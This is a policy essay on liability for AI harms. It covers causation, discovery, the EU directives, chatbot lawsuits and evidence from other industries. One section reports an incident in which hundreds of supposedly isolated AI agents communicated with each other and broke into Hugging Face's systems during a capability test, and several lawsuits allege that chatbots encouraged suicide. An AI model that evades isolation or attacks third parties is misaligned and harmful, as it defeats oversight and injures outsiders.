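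Proportional liability costs more to run because victims can bring weaker cases and sue more defendants at once, and the court has to settle on an exact probability. It can also produce larger errors in individual cases. The legal scholar David Kaye calculated that, with a $100 loss and a 40% chance that the defendant caused it, the usual rule is wrong by $40 on average and the proportional rule by $48. Shavell in effect replies that such errors matter less than whether people take care beforehand.

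Levmore defended the usual rule by arguing that plaintiffs who would otherwise get nothing will search harder for the real culprit. This is less convincing for AI, since the developer is usually better placed than the plaintiff to find out who was responsible. Porat and Stein suggested that whoever created the uncertainty, or could most easily have prevented it, should pay for it. A developer would then have to pay unless it had reliable logs showing that nobody had used its model for the attack. This gives developers a reason to keep records, although a court would have to decide what records it could reasonably expect.

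### Proving fault

Under negligence, the victim must show that the developer's carelessness, not just its system, caused the harm. Ben-Shahar borrows an example about a stadium that should have a ten-foot fence but has a nine-foot one. The owner is liable for a ball that clears the fence at nine and a half feet, but not for one that clears it at twelve, because a ten-foot fence would not have stopped that ball either.

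Suppose a court can see all the care a developer took and finds that it was moderate when it should have been high. High care would have cut the yearly chance of an accident from 2% to 1%, so there is only an even chance that it would have prevented this accident. The victim must show more than an even chance, so on a strict reading of the rule she loses, as does every other victim of that developer. Liability therefore gives the developer no reason to spend the extra $15m that high care costs, even though the court can see that it should have.

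Weil argues for strict liability partly because of this difficulty. A victim might be able to prove that a developer skipped a round of testing, but not that the test would have found the fault or that the developer would have acted on it. Ramakrishnan replies that courts have often relaxed the rule when it would defeat the claims of a whole class of deserving victims. For instance, when a company fails to warn of a danger, courts may presume that the victim would have heeded the warning. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and such an accident then happens, a jury may find that the negligence caused it.

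These precedents weaken Weil's argument, but they help only a plaintiff who has good evidence of carelessness. Ramakrishnan himself says that courts are more lenient about causation when fault is clear, and a plaintiff who cannot observe the developer's care may be unable to prove fault. Ramakrishnan also suspects that judges applying strict liability would quietly consider fault when causation was doubtful, or dismiss more cases for lack of proof.

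Ramakrishnan would make fault easier to prove by letting a jury infer carelessness from the malfunction itself. If a chatbot encourages a child to commit suicide, the family could seek damages without an expert to explain what the developer did wrong. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it had been careful. This would bring negligence closer to strict liability for obvious malfunctions, though a developer that could prove its care would still avoid damages. The approach would help plaintiffs less in the malware case, where the model did what its user asked.

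Ramakrishnan also disputes Weil's claim that negligence law cannot cover the decision to release a model at all. Pennsylvania's highest court has held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan doubts that juries would be more lenient towards a developer that said it could not predict or prevent its model's dangerous behaviour, and notes that developers have instead defended themselves by claiming they took reasonable precautions. If he is right, negligence law may restrain some reckless releases that Weil expects it to permit, but it would still do little about releases that look reasonable from outside.

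Some victims could not recover damages even with clear proof of fault, because negligence law seldom imposes a duty to avoid causing purely financial loss or emotional distress. If a carelessly built AI sales agent defrauds a customer, Ramakrishnan thinks the customer may have no negligence claim under existing law. He would therefore extend the developer's duty to cover acts by the AI that would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them.

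### What the records can show

In American lawsuits, discovery lets each side make the other hand over relevant documents and have its employees answer questions under oath. This gives plaintiffs a power that outsiders otherwise lack. A court can learn, for example, that a safety team asked for another month, or that a manager overruled it.

But a developer that expects discovery may avoid writing such things down or running tests that could produce bad news. A test result that shows a danger can help prove causation. It also shows that the developer knew of the danger, which exposes the developer to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan finds this especially worrying for AI because society relies heavily on developers to discover the risks of their own models. In his view, strict liability would be at most a partial remedy, because juries would still award more against a developer that had known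 of the danger. It could also make matters worse, because developers would have more to lose from evidence about causation. He concludes that AI needs regulation before any accident, with government or independent experts checking that developers investigate the risks.

Schwarcz and Wolff describe something similar after cyberattacks. Insurers supply lawyers to oversee the investigation, and the lawyers sometimes stop investigators from recording which safeguards were in place, because a plaintiff might obtain the record. Even the insurer may be unable to learn which precautions work as a result.

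In the worked example, suppose a $2m test would give a developer a chance to fix a fault, saving society an average of $5m a year. The developer should run the test. But if having the result on file would also add $4m a year to the damages the developer expects to pay, it saves money by skipping the test. A law requiring the test would solve this problem if an inspector could verify that the developer had run it properly.

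### The European directives

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, and this covers AI systems. A victim must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage, but she does not have to prove negligence. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

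Once the victim has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting trade secrets. If the manufacturer fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the victim shows that the product broke mandatory safety rules designed to prevent the kind of damage she suffered, or that an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.

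The court also presumes that a defect caused the damage if the product was defective and the damage is of a kind that typically results from such a defect. When technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the victim needs to show only that a defect, a causal link or both are likely. The court then presumes whichever of these she could not prove outright. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

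These rules put a developer at a disadvantage if it withholds records it has. They may have less effect on a developer that never created any, since the duty covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal. The victim must also know whom to sue. A hospital that cannot tell which model wrote the malware does not know which developer to ask for disclosure.

Another difficulty for the hospital is that only individuals can claim under the directive, so it could not recover its own losses. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used solely for professional purposes, and loss of data not used for professional purposes at all. Injured patients could sue, but they would have to show that a model was defective because it helped an attacker. If they succeeded, the attacker's part in the harm would not reduce what the developer owed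 them.

A manufacturer can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time, although member states may remove this defence in some circumstances. The defence could matter a great deal for AI because it protects developers from paying for dangers that nobody yet knows how to detect, and strict liability was supposed to give them a reason to research those dangers.

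A second proposal, the European Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, would have dealt with claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and did so later that year. The hospital would therefore have to rely on national negligence law.

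### Chatbot suits

The best-developed American cases concern people who talked to chatbots and then harmed themselves or someone else. Plaintiffs in these cases can usually identify the system, because the user's account contains the conversation. The two sides argue about what would have happened without that conversation.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was the first major test. Megan Garcia sued the company, which runs a chatbot app, after her teenage son's suicide. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let much of the case proceed, including the strict product liability claim, and later refused to allow an immediate appeal, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The decision to let those claims proceed meant only that they would be valid if Garcia's allegations were true. Character Technologies and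 Google agreed to settle the case and four related ones in January 2026, before a jury could decide whether the chatbot had caused the death.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide. They claim wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. OpenAI answered that Raine's "misuse" of ChatGPT was unforeseeable and had caused or contributed to the harm, as Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports. OpenAI also alleged that he had a mental illness before he used the chatbot.

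An earlier illness makes but-for causation harder to prove and also complicates proportional liability. In Ben-Shahar's example, smoking alone causes a disease in 4% of people and a certain product alone causes it in 1%, but 15% of people who both smoke and use the product get it. Ten of those percentage points arise only when the two causes are combined. Economists have proposed formulas for dividing them, but critics found that logic doesn't require any particular division. If a chatbot is much more dangerous to people who are already ill, a court must also decide how to divide the combined harm. For deterrence, the developer should take that harm into account when it could easily have prevented it, for instance by training the model to recognise such users.

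In February 2026, a California court coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI over psychological harm, including *Raine*. The plaintiffs' lawyers described eight of them in their motion, and five of those were wrongful death claims, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). In August, the judge was still approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers. A separate federal suit, *Lyons v. OpenAI*, concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly reinforced his delusions. Courthouse News reports that OpenAI asked the federal judge to dismiss or pause the suit because of the parallel state case, and that the judge accused the company of misstating the law.

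The suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University are closer to the malware example, because the victims were strangers to OpenAI and were harmed by a criminal who had used its chatbot. OpenAI argued that ChatGPT is not a product and that it is not liable when a criminal uses factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). It also said it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone. The plaintiffs amended their complaints, and in November 2026 OpenAI again asked the court to dismiss them (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). In suits over a mass shooting in Canada, OpenAI has rejected a comparison with psychotherapists, who must sometimes warn the authorities about a violent patient.

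Strict product liability applies only to products, and whether a chatbot is one remains unsettled. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that courts have usually treated software as a service, and Ramakrishnan finds that no state court has clearly resolved the question. Even if a chatbot is a product, the plaintiff would normally still have to prove a defect, whereas strict liability as economists use the term would make the developer pay for all the harm its model causes.

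A related trial suggests that plaintiffs can persuade juries that software caused harm to a user's mental health. A California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a child who used their platforms, and the judge upheld the verdict in June 2026. According to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*, the judge found substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed the plaintiff, regardless of the content the child saw there. Meta said it expected to win on appeal.

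### What the suits have revealed about care

According to Ramakrishnan, the Raine family alleges that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google by a day, cut months of planned safety evaluation to a week, and overruled staff who wanted more time. Florida's attorney general alleges that the company devoted 1% to 2% of its computing power to safety after promising 20%, according to The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman*. OpenAI replied in *Raine* that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly, including for its effects on users' mental health, and that the model had passed.

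These allegations are one side's account and have not yet been proved at trial. They concern things that leave records, such as launch dates, overruled objections and computing budgets. If discovery confirms them, it will have shown something about how careful OpenAI was that no regulator saw at the time. It would be much harder to establish from documents whether the tests OpenAI did run were any good.

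Plaintiffs have also cited OpenAI's safeguards in other areas as evidence of precautions it could have taken. The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old with epilepsy, allege that ChatGPT coached her to stop taking her medication and that she died as a result. Their complaint cites OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. Under the Model Spec, users cannot override the rule against reproducing copyrighted text, but the guidance on medical advice has less authority. The family argues that OpenAI therefore "knew how to build the guardrail", according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. The Raines similarly argue that OpenAI blocked requests for copyrighted material but not conversations about self-harm.

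This is a clever way to identify a precaution the developer could have taken, without access to its research, but it also gives developers a reason to publish vaguer rules. A legal duty to publish the rules could help if it specified how detailed they must be.

More evidence may emerge, because the number of suits is growing quickly. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on a single day in October 2026 and that private plaintiffs filed five more complaints that week. Ramakrishnan thinks plaintiffs will keep looking for evidence of fault even where they don't have to prove it, since proof of shocking conduct increases damages. Settlements can cut this search short, as in *Garcia*, which ended without a trial or public findings about what the company had done.

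### The Hugging Face breach

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and broke in. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out during a test of their hacking abilities, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

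OpenAI and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, did not publish detailed reports until late August. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), METR reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The safeguards meant to isolate the agents had failed, but to decide whether OpenAI had been negligent, a court would also ask what the company knew beforehand and what a reasonable developer would have done about it.

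Attribution was unusually easy in this case because OpenAI was running the agents itself, had records of what they did, and was willing to say so publicly. No human criminal came between the developer and the harm, so a plaintiff would have less trouble with proximate cause. But a product defect claim might fail because OpenAI had not sold the agents to anyone. Ramakrishnan cites this gap as a reason to rely on negligence, which covers a company's internal use of its models. Senators from both parties have since called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of such systems.

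A week's delay would not have prevented a lawsuit. But if an outsider had run a similar attack with a published model on rented computers, there might have been no records like OpenAI's, and Hugging Face would have been in the same position as the hospital.

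## Experiments and statistics from other industries

In theory, the threat of damages makes a firm more careful, even in ways that no court will see. This is hard to test, because care that regulators can't observe is usually hidden from researchers too. Economists have tested it in two ways. In a laboratory, they can let people choose whether to pay for a precaution and record every choice. Outside the laboratory, they can count accidents that carelessness causes, such as chemical spills, and check whether the number changes when the law changes.

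### Liability in the laboratory

*An Experimental Study of Single-Actor Accidents* (Kornhauser and Schotter, 1990) compared strict liability with negligence where only the injurer could prevent an accident. Subjects chose how much to spend on care over 35 rounds. In theory, the two rules should produce the same care if the court sets the negligence standard at the optimal level. Under negligence, subjects steadily took the care required, as long as the standard was not far above that level. Under strict liability, they spent too much in the early rounds and too little in the last ones.

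Under a negligence standard, subjects knew what they had to do. Under strict liability, they had to weigh a small risk against a certain cost, which they seem to have found harder. A company with analysts might do better, though it would also have to estimate the risk, which the experimenters set. Two other weaknesses of the experiment are that nobody else in the room lost money in an accident and that there was no group without liability to compare with.

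In *Relative Performance of Liability Rules*, Angelova, Armantier and colleagues (2013) added both a real victim and a group without liability. They recruited 192 undergraduates at the University of Jena in Germany. Subjects first earned their money by adding up numbers, so that they would think of it as their own, and the 180 best performers went on to the main experiment. Each injurer had 40 units of money, worth about €6.70, and each victim had 30 or 50 units. Every round carried a 5% chance of an accident that would wipe out the victim's money. The injurer could reduce this chance to 1% by paying one unit, and no other subject could see whether the injurer had paid.

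With no liability, the precaution costs money and saves the injurer nothing, so a selfish injurer should never pay for it. Under strict liability, it cuts his chance of losing at least 30 units by four percentage points, which saves him at least 1.2 units on average, so he should always pay. Under negligence, he should also always pay, because the precaution frees him from damages. The last row of the table is calculated from the average share of rounds in which subjects paid.

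| | No liability | Strict liability | Negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care predicted by theory | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Care that subjects took | 50% | 66% | 70% |
| Subjects who almost never paid | 27% | 8% | 10% |
| Subjects who almost always paid | 20% | 37% | 43% |
| Average chance of an accident | 3.0% | 2.4% | 2.2% |

Liability made subjects more careful, and the small difference between the two rules could easily be due to chance. But strict liability reduced the risk of an accident by only about a fifth, while theory predicted a reduction of four-fifths. The effect was smaller than predicted because many subjects protected strangers without any financial reason to, and many who had a financial reason did not act on it.

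Subjects may have been careless partly because the stakes were tiny. When the victim had 30 units, a strictly liable subject who skipped the precaution lost 0.2 units on average, or about three euro cents. People might take more care if they stood to lose $5m.

The care taken without liability seems to have come from conscience. Subjects who later described themselves as more selfish took less care than the others only when there was no liability. So liability worked mainly on selfish people, raising their care to roughly the level of the others. If companies are similar, liability would matter less for an AI developer whose leaders already worry about harming strangers than for its least scrupulous rival. The comparison is loose, since no student faced a competitor who would win customers by skipping the precaution.

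Liability might also make people less concerned about the harm they cause. In the second half of the experiment, subjects without liability took more care when the victim stood to lose 50 units than when he stood to lose 30. Subjects facing liability showed no such difference, and Angelova and colleagues suggest that liability had crowded out their concern. That would be worrying for catastrophes, where the harm far exceeds anything the developer could owe.

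An experiment by Deffains, Espinosa and Fluet suggests the opposite. In *Laws and Norms*, subjects chose actions that benefited themselves but could cost strangers money. They did so with no law, under strict liability or under a negligence rule. Enforcement was sometimes so weak that breaking the law was still profitable. Even then, liability made subjects behave better towards strangers, and strict liability seemed to have the larger effect. The published version, *Law and Norms*, finds that subjects gave more weight to others' uncompensated losses once a liability rule existed, whether or not it was strong enough to deter them. The Jena experiment provides only weak evidence against this, from one late-round comparison.

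Angelova and colleagues also tested what happens when the injurer can't pay in full. Strictly liable subjects took care 68% of the time when they could fully compensate the victim and 64% when they couldn't, a difference that could be chance. Theory predicted no difference, because the precaution was worth its price to anyone with at least 25 units to lose, and every subject had 35 or more. Those who couldn't pay in full resembled the developer with $1.6bn in the running example, which couldn't pay for a $2bn accident but would still take high care. Testing the judgment-proof problem would have required injurers with less than 25 units to lose, so the result doesn't show that judgment-proof firms would take care.

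The experiment also did not test the main advantage claimed for strict liability. The other subjects could not see whether the injurer had paid for the precaution, but the experimenters' computer, which acted as the court, always had that information. Under the negligence rule, he was not liable if he had paid. The similar results for the two rules therefore do not show how the rules would compare for a developer whose skimping would stay hidden even after an accident.

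### Moving the risk to firms with less to lose

Companies, unlike the students, can respond to liability by handing the risk to someone poorer. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins studied this in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990), which looked at dangers such as chemicals that cause disease decades after exposure. They compared more and less hazardous American industries between 1967 and 1980, while liability was growing, and found that small firms multiplied in the hazardous ones. They estimated that the wish to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations in the economy by about 20%.

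Their explanation was that a large company could buy a dangerous part or service from a small firm instead of producing it. If workers fell ill twenty years later, the small firm would have little money or would no longer exist. The study counted firms rather than precautions or injuries, so it can't show whether the small firms were less careful. Other changes in those years could also have favoured small firms in the same industries.

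Better evidence comes from *United States v. Bestfoods*, a 1998 Supreme Court ruling that changed when parent companies had to pay for their subsidiaries' pollution. Superfund, an American law of 1980, makes those responsible for a toxic site pay to clean it up, whether or not they were negligent. If a subsidiary polluted the site and went bankrupt, the government could sometimes pursue its parent. Before the ruling, the parent's liability depended on where the plant was. Federal courts in some regions held a parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary, or merely could have, while courts elsewhere generally required an abuse of the corporate form, such as fraud. The Supreme Court set a narrow rule for the whole country, making a parent liable only if there had been such abuse or if it had operated the polluting plant itself.

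*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) uses the ruling as a natural experiment. Parents of plants in the first group of regions gained protection, while those in the second group already had it. The study covers 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003, with an average of 2.8 plants each. It compares plants that belong to the same parent and use the same chemicals, so the results are unlikely to be due to careless companies happening to own plants in the regions where the law changed.

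In the five years after the ruling, newly protected plants released 5% to 9% more toxic waste into the ground than the others. Their output and employment did not change noticeably, so higher production does not explain the increase. The plants had cut back on prevention. Changes to the production process that reduce waste, such as modifying equipment, became 15% to 17% less common, although cheap measures such as better record-keeping did not. Investors seem to have recognized the value of the protection, as shares in the parent companies most exposed to the case gained about 1% around the oral arguments.

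The pattern fits the judgment-proof model well. Pollution rose most at subsidiaries close to insolvency, where a parent was most likely to have been left with the bill. It also rose mainly where the parent itself was in financial trouble or already had environmental liabilities, and where executives' pay rewarded risk-taking. Akey and Appel note that a Superfund clean-up costs $43m on average, and that three companies facing claims of between $2.1bn and $4.8bn all filed for bankruptcy, leaving the government with a fraction of what it had claimed.

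Other federal rules governed how working plants disposed of toxic waste throughout this period. Plants still became less careful when their parent companies' liability shrank, which suggests that liability had led them to take more care than the rules alone would have. This is the best field evidence here for combining liability with standards.

The main weakness is that plants reported their own emissions, although an Environmental Protection Agency audit found their figures to be within 3% of the auditors' in most industries. About 85% of the reports showed no ground pollution, so the result comes from a minority of plants. The agency may also have pursued nearly insolvent subsidiaries less after the ruling, which would have given them a separate reason to take less care.

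Complicated corporate structures may have a similar effect. The Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* reports that each additional layer of companies in a corporate group was associated with a 39% increase in toxic emissions. This correlation doesn't establish that the layers increase emissions, since companies with dirtier businesses may create more layers.

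These studies show firms escaping liability, but strict liability could still reduce accidents overall if enough firms can't escape it. Anna Alberini and David Austin studied this by relating records of spills and other accidental releases to the American states' own versions of Superfund. Some states adopted strict liability for toxic sites while others kept negligence, and they changed their laws at different times. Akey and Appel cite Alberini and Austin's 2002 paper, *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, as evidence that strict liability is associated with fewer environmental accidents. Alberini and Austin also found signs that small firms had taken on some of the riskier production under strict liability.

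The main difficulty is that states choose their laws. A state may adopt strict liability because it has many spills, which would make the law look ineffective. Another state may take pollution seriously and hire more inspectors in the same year it adopts the law, which would make the law look more effective than it is. Alberini and Austin studied why states adopted these laws and tried to adjust for those reasons, but their evidence is still weaker than evidence from a court ruling that took companies by surprise.

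### Making small firms answer for wells and fuel tanks

If small firms are careless because they can go out of business instead of paying for the harm they cause, requiring them to guarantee payment should make them more careful. Texas provided a test in the oil and gas industry. When a well stops producing, its owner is supposed to seal it to keep it from leaking into groundwater. Many small drillers instead went out of business and left the state to pay for the sealing. A 2001 law required every driller to obtain a bond, a guarantee that an insurer or bank would pay if the driller didn't. Starting in March 2002, the requirement applied to each driller when it renewed its yearly licence. The state assigned the renewal months, so a driller couldn't choose a late one.

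*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) uses state records on thousands of firms to measure what changed when drillers had to post a bond. About 10% of drillers left the industry in a normal year, and the bond requirement raised that share by five or six percentage points. The smallest drillers accounted for most of the increase.

| Size of driller | Left in the year before the requirement | Left in its first year |
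|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% |

The environmental record also improved. After the requirement applied, drillers leaving the industry abandoned about 0.025 wells for every lease they had operated, down from about 0.08. The total number of wells abandoned fell from about 16 a month to three. Violations of the state's rules fell by about 23% across the industry. The largest drillers, which could already pay for any damage they caused, hardly changed their behaviour.

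It is harder to tell how much of this came from greater care. *Risky business* (American Economic Association, 2019), a summary of the study, explains that some drillers improved their practices, while those with the worst records left and larger, more law-abiding firms took over much of their production. Small drillers that stayed also produced about 5% less, according to Boomhower. Groundwater is protected equally whether a careless driller reforms or leaves, but the distinction matters for AI policy because a rule that works mostly by excluding firms needs safer firms to take their place.

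Boomhower acknowledges that such a rule can exclude useful firms too, because fees and paperwork can push the price of a bond above the damage the insurer expects to pay for. But he found that some of the production Texas lost was so expensive that it may have been doing more harm than good.

The study's main weakness is that the requirement reached every driller within a year, so no comparable group of Texas drillers stayed free of it for long. Boomhower checked for this by repeating the analysis of small drillers' output for the three years before that year and the three years after it, and found no clear fall when they renewed their licences.

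Despite the bond, Texas had nearly 8,900 wells whose owners had gone bankrupt or disappeared, and at least eight had burst since October 2024 (Texas Tribune, 2025). One reason may be that a company can sell a well before it has to seal it. In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026) followed wells in California, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Texas from 1992 to 2023. They found that wells that earned little changed owners most often and tended to go to firms that also earned little.

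According to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), about 8% of wells change operators in a typical year. Five years after a sale, a well that no longer produces is five percentage points less likely to have been sealed than one that stayed with the same operator. The gap is widest when the buyer is a small firm. Part of the gap may have an innocent explanation, since small firms often have lower costs and can keep a poor well going for longer. But sealing a well typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000, and an owner can avoid that cost by selling the well to a firm that will never be able to pay it.

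A second test of compulsory insurance comes from petrol stations, whose underground fuel tanks can leak for years before anyone notices. In *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, Haitao Yin, Alexander Pfaff and Howard Kunreuther (2011) argued that neither liability nor regulation had worked well on its own, because small station owners could declare bankruptcy after a leak and agencies had too few inspectors to check every tank. They thought compulsory insurance could do better, since an insurer would charge more for a tank that was likely to leak.

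Yin, Kunreuther and Matthew White tested whether pricing insurance by risk reduces leaks from fuel tanks. Many states had public funds that paid for clean-ups and charged owners about the same whether their tanks were good or bad. Michigan ended its fund in the 1990s, and owners had to turn to private insurers, who priced each tank by its risk. The researchers used 14 years of records from individual stations to compare Michigan with states that kept their funds. Leaks fell by more than 20%, and they estimated that Michigan avoided more than 3,000 leaks in eight years.

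Because only one state made the switch, anything else that changed in Michigan at the time could have affected the result. The insurers could also find out a tank's age, what it was made of and whether it had a leak detector, and price accordingly. Texas insurers likewise set their prices by a driller's finances and safety record. In both cases, insurance gave firms a reason to take precautions that insurers could observe, or to build a good record over many years. Neither study shows insurers rewarding care that they could not observe and that did not affect a firm's record.

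### When customers already push for safety

Drillers and chemical plants mostly endanger people who buy nothing from them. When the likely victims are customers, the prospect of losing sales may also give a company reason to make its products safer. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), Polinsky and Shavell argued that for widely sold products, this market pressure may provide most of the incentive that liability would. Customers hear about a dangerous car from the press and stop buying it, and regulators can order a recall, so product liability adds little while its legal costs remain high.

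In "The Uneasy Case for Product Liability", Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell reviewed statistical research on small aircraft, cars and a childhood vaccine, and found no evidence that product liability had made any of them safer. The finding is notable because Shavell did much to develop the theory that liability leads to care. But a handful of studies can't settle the question, because customers and regulators also press for safety, and it is hard to separate their effects from those of the courts. John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky made a similar objection in a reply.

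But Polinsky and Shavell's argument covers only harm to customers, not harm to third parties such as the hospital attacked with AI-written malware. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, similarly expects insurers to improve safety much less for accidents to customers than for accidents to outsiders, because sellers already face market pressure to protect their customers. Polinsky and Shavell also assume that customers know the risk. Someone who tells a chatbot about his depression has little idea how often such conversations end badly, though newspapers have begun to report on the risk.

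### Liability and innovation

Liability may affect whether companies develop new products, as well as how safe those products are. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, studied large American manufacturers, using the firms' spending on liability insurance to measure their exposure to liability. Up to a point, firms with higher liability costs spent more on research and introduced more new products. For the average firm, liability raised research spending relative to sales by about 15%. Where liability costs were very high, the effect reversed, and firms innovated less.

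This makes sense if research can make a product safer. A company facing moderate damages redesigns the product, while one facing ruinous damages drops it. But Viscusi and Moore compared different firms, and industries with costly lawsuits may do more research for other reasons. A research budget also doesn't show how much of the money went to safety.

In *Tort Reform and Innovation*, Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo studied American states that limited what patients could recover from doctors and hospitals. Patents for medical devices then fell by about 14%, and they fell most in fields where patients sued most. This was probably because doctors who feared suits less had less use for devices that prevent mistakes. So liability had been encouraging some innovation, including by companies that the limits did not protect.

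Their other study found the opposite effect. In the late 1980s, jaw implants made by Vitek, a small company, began to fail. Vitek went bankrupt, and patients sued DuPont, the chemical company that had supplied a polymer used in the implants. DuPont won most of the cases but spent far more on lawyers than it had earned from Vitek. DuPont and other large suppliers then restricted sales to makers of permanent implants. Galasso and Luo found that patents for implants fell by about a third relative to patents for other medical devices. Suppliers' own research on polymers did not fall noticeably, because implants were a tiny part of their business.

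A company that provides a general-purpose AI model could find itself in DuPont's position. Suppose a small firm pays $50,000 a year to use the model in a device that adjusts patients' medication. If the device kills people and the firm goes bankrupt, the victims will sue the provider. The provider may decide that $50,000 isn't worth the risk and refuse all such customers, including those whose devices would save lives. In 1998 Congress responded to the implant problem by protecting suppliers that had only sold the material and had done nothing wrong. That remedy would be harder to apply to AI because, unlike the polymer, the model makes decisions, and those may have caused the harm.

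For Weil's proposals, these findings support moderate liability more clearly than very large awards. A $10bn near-miss award could lead a developer to invest in safety research or to give up a useful model, depending on whether research could remove the danger at a price the developer could afford.

### From frequent accidents to rare ones

The findings on corporate structure apply to AI more directly than the rest of this evidence, since an AI company can create a subsidiary as easily as a chemical company can. In *Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court treated appointing a subsidiary's directors, approving its budget and setting its general policies as normal oversight, which does not make a parent liable. If courts took the same approach to AI, a rich developer could control a poor subsidiary in these ways without having to pay when the subsidiary went bankrupt. A legislature that wanted the parent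 to pay would have to state that explicitly in the law.

The trade in old wells suggests that a developer could sell a model to a small firm with few assets once a newer one replaces it. The old model would bring in less money but could do as much harm as before, and the small firm would be responsible for monitoring it and fixing its faults. A rule requiring assets or insurance would therefore need to cover later owners as well as the company that trained the model.

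How much a firm has to lose also matters in both settings, but the Texas figures come from a very different industry. A fifth of the drillers had revenue of less than about $27,000 a year, and four-fifths had less than about $1.05m, in 2010 dollars. The rule hardly affected the largest firms, because a bond for sealing wells was small compared with what they already had at stake. Leading AI developers have far more money than these firms, but a large enough accident may still cause more damage than they can pay for, as it could for the smallest drillers.

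The field studies help least with rare catastrophes. Texas had thousands of drillers, and insurers and researchers could count thousands of tank leaks in a single state. Suppose five AI developers faced strict liability and took high care for ten years, while five others faced only a standard and took moderate care. In the running example, the first group would have a 60% chance of no accident and the second a 36% chance. About one time in five, neither group would have an accident, and nobody would learn which rule worked better. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a conventional statistical test, researchers would need about 2,300 developer-years under each rule. With five developers in each group, that would take more than 450 years.

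It would also be hard to find two comparable groups. Akey and Appel could compare plants because each plant was in one place and subject to one court's rule. A developer usually trains a model once and sells it everywhere. If California made developers strictly liable and Texas did not, the same model, tested with the same care, would serve customers in both states. Accident rates could then be identical even if California's law had made the developer much more careful. Researchers could look for a change over time, but models change so quickly that it would be hard to separate the law's effect from the effects of other changes.

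Common harms such as fraud and damaging advice may at least happen often enough to measure, if victims can tell that an AI system was involved. But as with near misses, a fall in these small harms would be evidence of a lower risk of catastrophe only if the same precautions prevent both.

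## Whether insurers can see what regulators cannot: the record in nuclear power and cybersecurity

Michigan's insurers could find out a fuel tank's age and whether it had a leak detector, but an AI developer's insurer would need to know how hard the developer had looked for faults in its models. If the insurer can't find out, a developer that buys insurance has less reason to take care than one that pays for harm out of its own funds, a problem economists call moral hazard. This problem affects most liability in practice, because insurers make 90% of all payments to injury victims, by some estimates that Trout cites.

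### How a premium can reward care

In the running example, an insurer that can see all of a developer's care charges $80m, $40m or $20m a year for $2bn of cover, with lower premiums for greater care, and the developer takes high care.

Now suppose the insurer cannot see how much care the developer takes. It might at first trust the developer and charge $20m. The developer would then save $35m a year by taking no care, and the insurer would expect to pay out $80m in claims. Once the insurer realised this, it would charge every developer $80m. A developer that still took high care would pay $115m in total instead of $80m, so none would. The premium would still limit how many models developers release, but it would not make those models safer, because the insurer would have the same problem as the regulator in finding out what the developer did.

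One of an insurer's two advantages over a regulator is that its own money is at stake. If it could see all the developer's care, the total cost would fall from $80m to $55m a year, so the insurer and the developer could together afford to spend up to $25m a year on inspections. But $20m of that gain comes from moderate care, which is easy to verify. Checking for the last $15m of care is worth only $5m a year, so an insurer would not do it if it cost more than that.

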